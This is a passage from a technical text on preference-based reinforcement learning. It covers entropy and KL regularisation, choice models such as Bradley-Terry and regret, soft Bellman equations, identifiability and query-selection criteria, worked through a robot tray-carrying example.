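Suppose the tray robot can take a corner fast, at medium speed or slowly, with action values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the old policy chooses among them uniformly. With a single state, the baseline cancels and the new probabilities are proportional to exp(Q/η). The last column gives the proportion of trajectory pairs from the new policy in which the two trajectories take the corner at different speeds, since only those pairs provide information about this choice.

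| Temperature η | Fast | Medium | Slow | KL from the old policy (nats) | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 61% |
| 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 47% |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 23% |

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. At a temperature of 0.25, only about 3% of pairs compare the slow option with one of the others. If the current utility undervalues slow cornering, the person will rarely get a chance to correct the error.

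Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning keeps a policy random by adding a bonus αH(π(·|s)) to the utility of every step, where H is the entropy of the action probabilities and α is the temperature. For a single decision, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). Over many steps, the critic's value estimates also include future bonuses, so the policy may give up some utility to reach states where it has more options.

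Developers of language models usually subtract a penalty τ KL(π‖π_ref) instead, where π_ref is a fixed reference policy, typically the model before this stage of training. For a single decision, the best policy is then proportional to π_ref exp(Q/τ). If the reference is uniform over three actions, the KL divergence is log 3 − H(π), so the penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus. So in the corner example, all three methods produce the same first update if their temperatures are equal, but different later ones.

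| | Entropy bonus | Relative-entropy bound | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer sets | temperature α | distance ε | temperature τ |
| Policy after an update | ∝ exp(Q/α) | ∝ old policy × exp(Q/η) | ∝ reference × exp(Q/τ) |
| More updates with the same Q | no change | less and less random | no change |
| Doubling Q | less random | no change | less random |

With the action values held constant and a bound of 0.08 per update, the probability of fast cornering rises from 0.33 to 0.51, 0.69, 0.86, 0.97 and then 1. With a bound of 0.66, it reaches 1 on the second update. A tighter bound slows the loss of variety but does not prevent it. Once an action's probability falls to zero, it stays there, because the update only multiplies old probabilities.

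This is awkward when the utility keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues trained their simulated robots with trust region policy optimization, which also limits how far each update can move the policy. They warn that relying on this limit for exploration can lead to too little exploration if the reward function is changing, so they added an entropy bonus of 0.01 on all robot tasks except a swimming one, where they used 0.001. They adjusted no other setting of the reinforcement learning algorithms. They did not test the robots without the bonus, so its contribution is unknown.

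*Human-guided Robot Behavior Learning* (Zhan, Tao and Cao, 2020) uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning partly for the same reason. It reports a reduction of about 99.8% in human time, but its system also trains a network to answer queries in place of the person, so the reduction is not evidence about entropy.

Developers use a KL penalty to a fixed reference for another purpose, which is to balance the learned reward against the loss of abilities the model acquired earlier (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*). Whether the penalty also affects the comparisons depends on when they are collected. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) describes both cases for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the offline case, the reference policy generates all the responses before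 training, and the penalty changes only the final policy. In the online case, the learner updates its policy over successive rounds, so the penalty can also change which responses people compare.

### The scale of the utility

Comparisons determine the scale of the utility poorly, which affects methods with a fixed temperature. If we double the action values in the corner example to 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 instead of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. With a bound of 0.08 instead of a fixed temperature, η doubles from about 1 to about 2, so the probabilities stay the same.

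Multiplying Q, η and v by the same positive number c multiplies every term in the dual function g by c. So when Q is scaled by c, the minimum moves to cη and cv, and the weights stay the same because they depend only on (Q − V)/η. For the whole algorithm to be unaffected by the scale of the utility, the critic's values must also scale with it, and some penalties on the LSTD regression can disturb that slightly.

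Changes in scale are common. In the tray example, widening the prior lengthened the MAP estimate without changing its direction. If two actions differ by one unit of speed, a policy with a temperature of 1 picks the faster one with probability 0.52 under the narrowest prior and 0.85 under the widest. With unpenalised maximum likelihood on separable data, the weights never stop growing, so an entropy bonus of constant size gradually loses its effect even if the person answers no more questions.

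Christiano and colleagues avoid this by normalising the learned reward to a standard deviation of 1 in the robot tasks and 0.05 in the Atari games. The entropy bonus is 0.01 in nearly all of these tasks, so it is 20 times as strong relative to the reward in Atari. They note that changing the learning rates and the bonus instead would have been equivalent.

A relative-entropy bound ignores the scale of the utilities, so it also discards information about how much evidence supports them. With a Gaussian prior, the estimated weights start near zero and usually grow as consistent answers accumulate, so a policy with a fixed temperature stays random until there is some evidence to act on. If the action values were 0.01, 0.005 and 0, which could easily be noise, AC-REPS with a bound of 0.08 would still move the action probabilities to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Wirth and colleagues suggest coupling ε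 to the confidence of the utility estimate, but leave this to future work.

### Regret bounds under a KL penalty

Recent theory suggests that a KL penalty can make online learning more efficient. Efficiency is usually measured by regret, the total amount by which the learner falls short of the best possible policy over T rounds. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves a regret bound for learning from comparisons that grows with √T, up to logarithmic factors. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that grows only with log T for learners that observe numerical rewards, and say that their results extend readily to comparisons. At T = 10,000, √T is 100 and log T is about 9, although the bounds also contain constants.

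The faster rate comes from the way the penalty softens the policy's response to errors. Let J be the expected utility minus the penalty, π* the policy that maximises J under the true utility, and π̂ the policy that maximises it under the estimate. Using the exponential form of π*, we get

J(π*) − J(π̂) = τ KL(π̂‖π*) ≈ Var(error)/(2τ)

where the error is the difference between the estimated and true utilities of an action, and the variance is over actions drawn from π*. The approximation holds for small errors. In the corner example with τ = 1, overestimating the slow option by 0.2 costs about 0.003, and halving the error cuts the cost to a quarter. A policy that simply takes the action with the highest estimate can lose an amount proportional to the error itself, because a small error can reverse the order of two actions. If the squared error shrinks like 1/t, the penalised losses add up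 to something like log T and the unpenalised ones, in the worst case, to something like √T.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) extends the efficient rates to comparisons, under both the Bradley-Terry model and more general preference models. Its method is greedy because it uses the best penalised policy for the current estimate, without an extra bonus for uncertain responses. This can work because the penalty already guarantees some exploration. If utilities lie between 0 and B, no action's probability can fall below exp(−B/τ) times its probability under the reference. For B = 1, that factor is 0.37 at a temperature of 1 but only 0.00005 at a temperature of 0.1, so the guarantee would take a very long time to be useful at the lower temperature.

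These results are weaker than they appear because they measure regret against the best penalised policy. At a temperature of 1, that policy earns an expected utility of 0.66 in the corner example, whereas always cornering fast earns 1. The difference of 0.34 recurs in every round but does not count as regret. Lowering the temperature τ shrinks this difference but weakens the guarantee, because Zhao and colleagues' bound is proportional to 1/τ.

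It is also unclear how much such fast rates depend on the KL divergence in particular. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) notes that earlier proofs rely on the exponential formula for the best policy, which is specific to KL. The paper examines whether any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola, would give the same rate.

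### Bounds that are too tight or too loose

None of these theorems gives a value of ε for AC-REPS, so the designer has to find one by trial. If the bound is very tight, new trajectories look much like the old ones, so the person's answers add little information. With a loose bound, the policy closely follows a utility estimate that may be based on two or three answers, and the comparisons that could correct the estimate become rare.

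Wirth tested values of ε from 0.1 to 0.5 on four simulated tasks, with 30 runs per setting. In the pendulum task, results improved as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.2 and got worse at higher values, first among the least successful runs. In a small grid world, looser bounds made typical runs slightly faster, and Wirth considers about 0.3 the best compromise. The choice of ε made little difference in the acrobot and bicycle-balancing tasks.

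Wirth's algorithm can return to older policies, which probably hid some of the damage from loose bounds. A new answer can change the estimated quality of every earlier policy, so each update starts from whichever past policy looks best under the new utility. In the grid world, the algorithm went back 2.6 policies on average at ε = 0.1 and 4.4 at ε = 0.5. Going back often restores randomness that later updates had removed.

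Without this correction, recovery can be slow. Suppose four updates with a bound of 0.08 have raised the probability of fast cornering to 0.97, and a new answer then reverses the action values. The policy needs five more updates before it favours slow cornering. A policy with an entropy bonus does not depend on its earlier versions in this way, so it can change as soon as the critic's values do.

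When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the data were too narrow, and the reward network learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies. In the robot tasks, their full method collects a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy and the rest throughout training, at a decreasing rate.

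In *E2HiL*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained physical robot arms while a person stepped in to correct mistakes. They estimated how each recorded action would change the policy's entropy, and excluded actions that would reduce it sharply or barely affect it. Over ten tasks, they report a 24.9% improvement in success rates and 9.3% fewer interventions than with existing methods. This supports the view that losing entropy too fast is harmful, but the people gave corrections instead of comparisons, so the experiments do not show whether slower entropy loss improves a utility estimate.

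### Behaviour that random actions rarely reach

Even a uniformly random policy can miss important behaviour. If a manoeuvre requires ten particular actions in a row and the robot has three options at each step, a uniform policy has a 1 in 59,049 chance of completing it per attempt. With one attempt in each of 400 trajectories, the chance of seeing it at all is less than 1%. A larger entropy bonus cannot help, because a uniform policy already has the highest possible entropy.

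Wirth and colleagues ran into this problem in the acrobot task. Few trajectories of a random policy reach the goal within the 500-step limit, and most pairs are uninformative because the comparisons depend on how quickly the robot gets there. They ensured that every run included a preference within the first three updates, which a designer could not count on in a real application.

People can sometimes ease the problem by rewarding partial progress. In the driving game Enduro, an agent exploring at random seldom passes other cars. Christiano and colleagues found that learning was difficult both with the game's own score and with synthetic answers based on it. Human judges tended to prefer any clip that showed progress towards passing a car, and the policy trained on their answers did better than the one trained on the score. Judges can reward partial progress only if some of it appears in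 the clips.

Another approach is to seek variety in the states that the robot visits. A robot that steps left or right at random has the highest possible action entropy, but after 100 steps it is typically only about 10 steps from its starting point. A robot that always steps right has zero action entropy and visits 101 different positions. State-entropy methods therefore maximise

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

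where d(s) is the proportion of time that the policy spends in state s. *SEMDICE* (2025) describes the aim as a policy that covers the whole state space equally well, so that it can adapt quickly to a reward that is unknown in advance. That makes the method suitable for the first round of preference learning, when the learner has no utility estimate. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, includes a pretraining phase of this kind, with state entropy as the only reward.

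The difficulty is measuring d(s). *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, calls state entropy notoriously hard to estimate and optimise. A common substitute, which *URLB* (2021) includes among its baselines, rewards the policy for reaching states far from their nearest neighbours in the data:

reward ∝ Σⱼ log‖z − zⱼ‖

The vector z contains features of the current state, and the zⱼ are its K nearest neighbours among other recorded states. A large distance suggests that the policy rarely visits that region. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) instead computes the policy from eigenvectors, which avoids estimating visit frequencies from repeated runs. The paper tests this only in grid worlds where every action has a predictable result.

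State-entropy pretraining makes the first set of comparisons more varied, but it explores states whether or not they matter to the person. The nearest-neighbour version, like the linear program, also depends on the units of the features, because a feature recorded in smaller units has larger values and dominates the distances. Once the policy starts to optimise the learned utility, its behaviour can narrow again. *UBP2* (2026) contrasts such passive collection of trajectories with planning that seeks out behaviour the learner is uncertain about.

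## Entropy inside the inference: how it changes what is learned

Researchers have also used entropy in step 1 of the cycle, where the learner estimates w from the comparisons it already has. They have used it to derive the likelihood, penalise overconfident predictions, and link a person's utility function to the behaviour that person considers best.

### The entropy principle behind Bradley-Terry

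Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, starts from demonstrations. Many probability distributions over trajectories have the same average features as the demonstrations. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, because any other would add assumptions that the demonstrations do not support:

maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ)
subject to Σ P(τ) ψ(τ) = ψ̂ and Σ P(τ) = 1

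Here ψ̂ is the average feature sum of the demonstrations. We give the first constraint a vector of Lagrange multipliers w and the second a multiplier μ. Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

−log P(τ) − 1 + w·ψ(τ) + μ = 0, and so P(τ) = exp(w·ψ(τ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·ψ(τ)) over all trajectories. The multipliers have become utility weights. Putting this solution back into the problem leaves a dual problem, which is to minimise log Z(w) − w·ψ̂. That is the average negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations, so maximising entropy and maximising likelihood lead to the same w.

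This derivation assumes a deterministic environment. If an action yields a utility of 1 or 0 with equal probability, the formula makes the good outcome 2.7 times as likely as the bad one, even though the demonstrator cannot influence which one occurs. Ziebart's later version (2010) maximises only the entropy of the actions given what has happened so far, and leaves the transition probabilities unchanged.

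The same argument works for comparisons. Let pₖ be the probability that a model gives to the person's answer in comparison k. The model expects the person to choose features that fall short of the observed choice by (1 − pₖ)Δₖ on average. If the expected and observed features must agree in total, the problem is

maximise Σₖ H(pₖ) subject to Σₖ (1 − pₖ) Δₖ = 0

With multipliers w, setting the derivative to zero gives log((1 − pₖ)/pₖ) + w·Δₖ = 0, so pₖ = σ(w·Δₖ), which is the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1. Substituting this back turns the objective into −Σ log σ(w·Δₖ). Minimising that over w is maximum likelihood, so the standard estimator already contains an entropy principle.

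We can check this on the tray example with its fourth, contradictory answer. Maximum likelihood gave the four answers probabilities of 0.60, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30. The constraint holds for speed, since 0.40 × 2 + 0.30 × 1 − 0.40 × 1 − 0.70 × 1 = 0. With only the three consistent answers, no probabilities below 1 satisfy the constraint, so the entropy principle does not stop the weights from growing without limit. A Gaussian prior does, because it no longer requires the features to match exactly. Under the prior N(0, I), the sum Σ(1 − pₖ)Δₖ at the MAP estimate equals the estimate itself, (0.59, 0.59).

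Zhu and colleagues model both demonstrations and comparisons with Plackett-Luce, which extends Bradley-Terry to choices among more than two options. A comparison is a choice between two trajectories, and a demonstration is a choice among all possible ones. Comparisons therefore take less computation, because their normalising sum has two terms while Z(w) may have billions. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, avoid the large sum by treating a demonstration as preferred only to the trajectories that the agent has produced.

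### An entropy penalty on predicted answers

A designer can also add entropy to the training loss itself. For one comparison with utility difference x = w·Δ and predicted probability p = σ(x), the loss becomes

−log p − λH(p)

The second term lowers the loss when the prediction is uncertain, so it penalises confidence. Since the derivative of H(p) with respect to p is log((1 − p)/p) = −x, the derivative of the loss with respect to x is

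(1 − p)(λ p x − 1)

This is zero when p·x = 1/λ. Below that point the loss falls as x grows, and above it the loss rises.

| λ | Utility difference x | Predicted probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.07 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

In the tray example, λ = 0.5 gives a weight vector of about (1.95, 1.95), which has the same direction as the MAP estimate and is just over three times as long.

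A Gaussian prior also keeps the estimate finite, but the two respond differently to evidence. For a feature difference of length 1, a prior variance of about 23 produces the same estimate as λ = 0.5 after one answer. Suppose the person then faces the same pair again and again, and always gives the same answer:

| Identical answers | p with the entropy penalty | p with the Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|
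| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.997 |

The entropy penalty counts once per answer, so its strength relative to the data never changes, whereas the data gradually outweigh the prior, which counts only once. If a person chooses the same option 90% of the time, a learner with λ = 0.5 and unlimited data will predict 79% for that option. To avoid this, the designer would have to reduce λ as the answers accumulate.

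The prior also handles two cases that the entropy penalty does not. If a feature never varies within a pair, such as the distance from bystanders, the penalty places no limit on its weight, whereas the prior pulls that weight to zero. The penalised loss also flattens out for large x (with λ = 0.5 it rises by only 0.06 between its minimum and infinity), so with the penalty alone, an optimiser that starts with very large weights may hardly move.

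Neither method adds information about the person, unless the designer bases the prior on something known about people. Setting λ to 0.5 or the variance to 23 is a choice about how far to trust one answer. The entropy penalty is not a model of how someone answers, because the factors p·exp(λH(p)) for the two possible answers add up to more than 1. We can read exp(λ Σ H(pₖ)) as a prior, but it is an unusual one because it changes with the questions the learner asks.

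### The soft Bellman equations

Entropy has a further role in models of what the person regards as good behaviour. Suppose a policy maximises utility plus an entropy bonus with temperature α. Its values then satisfy

Q(s, a) = u(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]
V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α)
π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

These are the soft Bellman equations. The ordinary version has V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a), and the soft version approaches it as α falls to zero. The third equation can be rearranged to give the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), as

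A(s, a) = α log π(a|s)

In the corner example, with action values of 1, 0.5 and 0 and α = 1, V is 1.68. The advantages are −0.68, −1.18 and −1.68, and exponentiating them gives the action probabilities 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Even the best action has a negative advantage, because V includes an entropy bonus in addition to the expected action value.

Economists derive the same equations without assuming that people like randomness. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they assume that a person always takes the best action, but that the utility of each action includes a random shock only that person can see. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail, the choices look random to an outsider and follow the third equation exactly. Choice data alone can't distinguish the two explanations, but the difference matters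 for a robot, which gains nothing by imitating randomness that comes from shocks it can't observe.

### Learning values or policies directly

Most PBIRL methods estimate the utility and then search for a good policy. The soft Bellman equations allow a learner to skip one of these steps. In Inverse Preference Learning, the method that Hejna and Sadigh (2023) present in *Inverse Preference Learning*, the learner has no separate utility network. Rearranging the first equation gives

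u(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

so for a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one utility function. The program puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, adjusts Q to fit the answers, improves the policy, and repeats.

This substitution causes a problem because comparisons cannot identify a constant added to the utility of every step. Adding c to each step raises Q by c/(1 − γ), which is 100c at γ = 0.99, so Q can keep growing without fitting the answers any better. Hejna and Sadigh therefore penalise the squared utilities that Q implies. They prove that the method then converges to the best policy for the penalised utility if the penalised loss is strictly convex and the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm converges. The method reaches the same conclusions as an ordinary penalised estimator, with one fewer network to train.

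Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), by Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, instead removes the reinforcement learning step, and to do so it changes the choice model. It assumes that people compare the sums of advantages along two segments, not the sums of utilities. Replacing each advantage with α log π gives the loss

−log σ(α Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁺|sₜ⁺) − α Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁻|sₜ⁻))

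where + marks the preferred segment and − the rejected one. Training raises the probability of the actions in preferred segments relative to those in rejected ones, without any value function or simulator. The unknown constant disappears too, because action probabilities must sum to 1.

If people do answer this way, then with unlimited data the method recovers the optimal policy. Hejna and colleagues also prove that for any amount of data, the learned policy is optimal for some utility function. This second guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because any policy that gives every action a positive probability is optimal for the utility α log π(a|s), even if it was not trained on any answers.

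With limited data, the loss leaves much of the policy undetermined. If the person has compared only fast and medium cornering, the loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. Policies that assign fast, medium and slow cornering probabilities of (0.72, 0.18, 0.10) and (0.08, 0.02, 0.90) therefore fit equally well, although the second nearly always takes the slow option, which nobody has judged. To address this, Hejna and colleagues offer versions with additional terms that keep the policy close to the data.

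In simulated robot manipulation, they report that CPL matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per segment, it outperformed those methods on five of six tasks. Because CPL changes both the choice model and the training algorithm, we cannot tell from these results which change helped.

The entropy term also has the odd side effect of making the choice model penalise segments that pass through states with several equally good actions. Suppose one segment passes through a state with a single possible action, and another through a state with three equally good ones. Neither contains a mistake. With α = 1, the advantages are 0 and −log 3, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first segment 75% of the time. Over five such steps, without discounting, this rises to 99.6%. A small α reduces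 the effect, but there is no evidence that people judge behaviour this way.

### The 2025 equivalence theorem

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a closely related result for comparisons between single actions. They assume that a person in state s prefers action a to action b with probability σ(β[Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b)]), where Q* solves the soft Bellman equations at temperature α. The learner predicts the answer as σ(κ[log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)]), where κ is a number the designer chooses. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the two probabilities agree for every pair, which requires

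π(a|s) ∝ exp((β/κ) Q*(s, a))

If κ/β equals α, this is the policy that maximises utility plus the entropy bonus, so learning from preferences and entropy-regularised reinforcement learning have the same solution.

The proof assumes a separate probability for every state and action, and a dataset in which each pair of actions is equally common. The condition on κ is harder to meet in practice, because β describes the person and nobody knows it in advance. With the wrong κ, the policy's temperature differs from the one used in the values behind it, and in tasks with several steps the policy is generally not optimal at either temperature.

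Khorasani and colleagues' experiments do not test these assumptions. In a grid world, simulated annotators compared whole trajectories by total reward instead of single actions by Q*. A majority vote among 500 annotators turned a 55% preference into one of about 99%. The best setting was κ = 0.001, for which the theorem predicts an almost deterministic policy. At κ = 10⁻⁸ the policy was too random, the opposite of what the theorem predicts. The loss has almost no slope at that setting, so training probably barely changed the policy.

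### What behaviour leaves undetermined

A learned policy is enough for a robot that stays in the same environment. A robot that moves to a new one needs the utility function, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much of it a policy reveals. They assume that we know the soft-optimal policy, the transition rule, α and γ perfectly. For any function v(s) whatsoever, the utility

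u(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

produces exactly that policy, with v as its value function. With 10 states and 3 actions, the utility has 30 unknown numbers. The policy supplies only 20, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, and the remaining 10 are the values of v.

Suppose a robot can take a left door into room L or a right door into room R, and its policy uses both doors equally often. Under one utility that fits this behaviour, the doors and rooms are all equally good. Under another, the left door is worth 1 more than the right, and being in room R is worth just enough more than being in room L to compensate. If a builder then changes the corridor so that both doors lead to room R, the robot is still indifferent under the first utility but favours the left door under the second.

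Observing behaviour in the altered building would answer the question. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that we can recover a utility up to a constant if we observe optimal behaviour for it in two sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. An entropy bonus makes this possible because the probability of each action then reflects how strongly it is preferred, whereas without the bonus the policy shows only which action is best.

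Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study what we can learn from N demonstrated steps. Their method first estimates the policy by penalised maximum likelihood, then chooses the v that minimises the average squared utility, which makes the answer unique under their assumptions. The squared error of the estimated utility shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, apart from logarithmic factors and any error that arises because the chosen policy class cannot represent the demonstrator. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general.

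However, the estimate converges to the smallest utility that explains the policy, which may not be the demonstrator's own. In the two-door example, the method would choose the explanation with the smaller utility, and more demonstrations in the same building would not change that choice. The rule resembles a Gaussian prior whose influence never fades, because behaviour in one environment contains no evidence about v.

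### Summed reward or regret

Both Inverse Preference Learning and the standard estimators assume that people compare segments by total utility. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare them by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best ones:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

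Here V* and Q* are ordinary optimal values, without entropy. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the sum simplifies to V*(start) − (total utility + V*(end)), so regret also depends on where a segment begins and ends.

A robot loses 1 unit per step until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both segments total −2, so the summed model predicts a 50% preference for each. The first segment has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the robot wastes two steps and needs two more to undo them. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of answers will favour the first.

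To find out how people choose, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned $50 at its destination and lost $50 if it hit a sheep, and each step usually cost $1 or $2. After playing the game, each subject compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. Knox and colleagues excluded subjects who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people. They then computed each model's probabilities from the true rewards, fitting only a scale factor.

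| Choice model | Average loss on held-out answers | Typical probability of the observed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last column converts the loss into a geometric mean. Regret predicts the answers better, but neither model predicts them well. A separate test supports the main idea. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to prefer the segment that ended in a better position relative to its start, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

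When Knox and colleagues learned reward functions from these answers, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the summed model with training sets of roughly 18 to 90 answers. With about 180 answers or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, although the regret model usually did slightly better. The summed model reached this level only after a second round of data collection designed to improve its results. Before that, it had done worse than random behaviour.

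The experiment used one deterministic game whose rewards the subjects had just learned. It is good evidence that people look beyond total reward in such a game, but weaker evidence about how they judge a task by their own standards. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best decision, which becomes less plausible as tasks get harder. Knox and colleagues suspect that training and the wording of the question can affect whether people judge the decision or its outcome.

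The difference matters most when luck is involved. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble earns r or −10 with equal chances. The gamble is the better choice only if r exceeds 10. A person who judges outcomes without error prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, whether r is 9 or 11, so the learner can't tell from the answers which action is better. If the person makes errors, the learner could in principle tell from how often they occur, but with β = 1 it would have to distinguish one mistake in 8,000 answers from one in 60,000. A person who judges by regret prefers the better action regardless of how the gamble turned out.

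Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers from the regret model always determine the set of optimal policies, and that unlimited answers from the summed model sometimes do not. However, two utilities that differ only by Cao and colleagues' function v give every segment the same regret, so regret-based answers cannot distinguish them. Their summed rewards differ whenever the segments start or end in different states. If people judged by summed reward, noisy comparisons could determine the utility up to a constant and a scale, which would be more useful in a new environment.

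Regret also takes a lot of computation, because V* and Q* depend on the utility the learner is trying to find. Knox and colleagues approximate them by storing the average feature sums of a set of policies and, for each candidate w, using roughly the best value among them. Hejna and colleagues accept the evidence for regret but call such algorithms brittle, since researchers had tested them only in grid worlds with linear or tabular rewards. Their alternative, CPL, uses the soft version of regret rather than the version Knox and colleagues tested.

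### When the choice model is wrong

A learner that assumes the wrong choice model can get even the sign of a weight wrong. The robot in the earlier example loses 1 unit per step, and here it can also collect coins worth 0.5 each. In one segment, it takes two steps towards the goal. In the other, it takes two steps away and picks up a coin, for a regret of 3.5. A person who judges by regret prefers the first segment 97% of the time.

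Now suppose the learner assumes summed reward. Both segments have two steps, so the coin is the only feature that differs. To explain the 97%, the learner must conclude that a coin is worth −3.5.

| Estimator | Answers | Estimated value of a coin (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | unlimited | −3.5 |
| Entropy penalty, λ = 0.5 | unlimited | −1.8 |
| Posterior with prior N(0, 1) | 1,000 | −3.4, standard deviation 0.18 |
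| Posterior with prior N(0, 1) | 10,000 | −3.5, standard deviation 0.06 |

As answers accumulate, the posterior narrows around the wrong value. With 1,000 answers, the true value is already more than 20 standard deviations away. A posterior describes uncertainty about w assuming the likelihood is right, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the likelihood is wrong.

The error would show up in a comparison between two routes of equal length from the same start to the goal, where only one passes a coin. The person chooses the route with the coin 62% of the time, but the learner predicts 3%. More held-out comparisons of the previous kind would not expose the error, because the model correctly predicts their 97% choice rate.

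A Bayesian learner could also give both choice models some prior probability and update on the answers. In the data of Knox and colleagues, the regret model's advantage of 0.05 per answer adds up to about 90 over 1,812 answers. If the answers were independent, the odds in its favour would be e⁹⁰ to 1. The answers came from only 50 people, so the real evidence is weaker, but the learner would still be almost certain of the regret model, even though that model gives the observed answer a typical probability of only 0.57. The calculation compares only these two models, and people may follow neither.

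The designer can sometimes avoid choosing between the two models by comparing complete trajectories that start in the same state. If the environment is deterministic, the regrets of two such trajectories differ by the difference in their total utility, so both models predict the same answers. Short clips are quicker to judge, but the two models disagree on them because clips can start and end anywhere.

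## Exploring with the posterior: which behaviour to try and which question to ask

A posterior shows which parts of the utility remain uncertain after the comparisons. A learner can use this to decide which behaviour to try (steps 2 and 3 of the cycle) and which pair to show the person (step 4).

Choosing which behaviour to try and choosing which question to ask are separate problems. A robot that has never cornered fast cannot find out whether the person likes fast cornering, because it has no such trajectory to show. Even once it has the trajectories, it must choose which pairs to ask about, because 1,000 trajectories form 499,500 pairs and a person may be willing to judge only 60. In a simulator, trying out behaviour is easy and the person's time is the main limit. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) studies the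 case where trials are as limited as questions, as they might be in a clinical experiment.

### Criteria for choosing a question

Planning the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so most methods greedily score each candidate pair of trajectories under the current posterior and ask about the one that scores best. We write p̄ for the predicted probability that the person picks the first trajectory, averaged over the posterior.

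Volume removal favours the question whose answer should rule out the most weight vectors. If people never erred, each answer would eliminate all the weights on one side of a boundary. With noisy answers, a weight vector loses density in proportion to how badly it predicted the answer, and the score of a pair becomes

1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)² = 2p̄(1 − p̄)

This is highest at p̄ = 0.5. For pairs, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) shows that the criterion amounts to maximising the volume removed by whichever of the two answers removes less. The criterion is flawed, because two identical trajectories give a p̄ of exactly 0.5, and *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) proves that no other pair can score higher. The paper concludes that volume removal has worked in practice only because optimisers get stuck at local optima, which happen to be more informative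 than the global one.

Under a disagreement criterion, the learner asks about the pair of trajectories on which several plausible utilities disagree most. In an ensemble, this is the pair with the highest variance in the networks' votes, v(1 − v), where v is the share of networks that rank the first trajectory higher. Zhou and Biyik call this the most common uncertainty-based criterion. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, instead search the posterior samples for two weight vectors that are both probable and far apart, maximising p(wᵢ)p(wⱼ) + μ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, and show the person the best trajectory for each.

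Two further criteria look for good trajectories rather than for knowledge of w. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a new trajectory τ would beat the best one so far, counting a loss as zero:

EI(τ) = E[max(0, U(τ) − U(τ_best))]

Expected utility of selection is the average utility of whichever trajectory the person picks from the pair, so it accounts for the person's mistakes. In the tray example, one candidate has one more unit of speed and one less of smoothness than the best trajectory so far, a difference of (1, −1). Its expected improvement is 0.32, but the expected utility of selection exceeds the utility of the best trajectory by only 0.14, because the person sometimes picks the worse of the two.

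### Information gain

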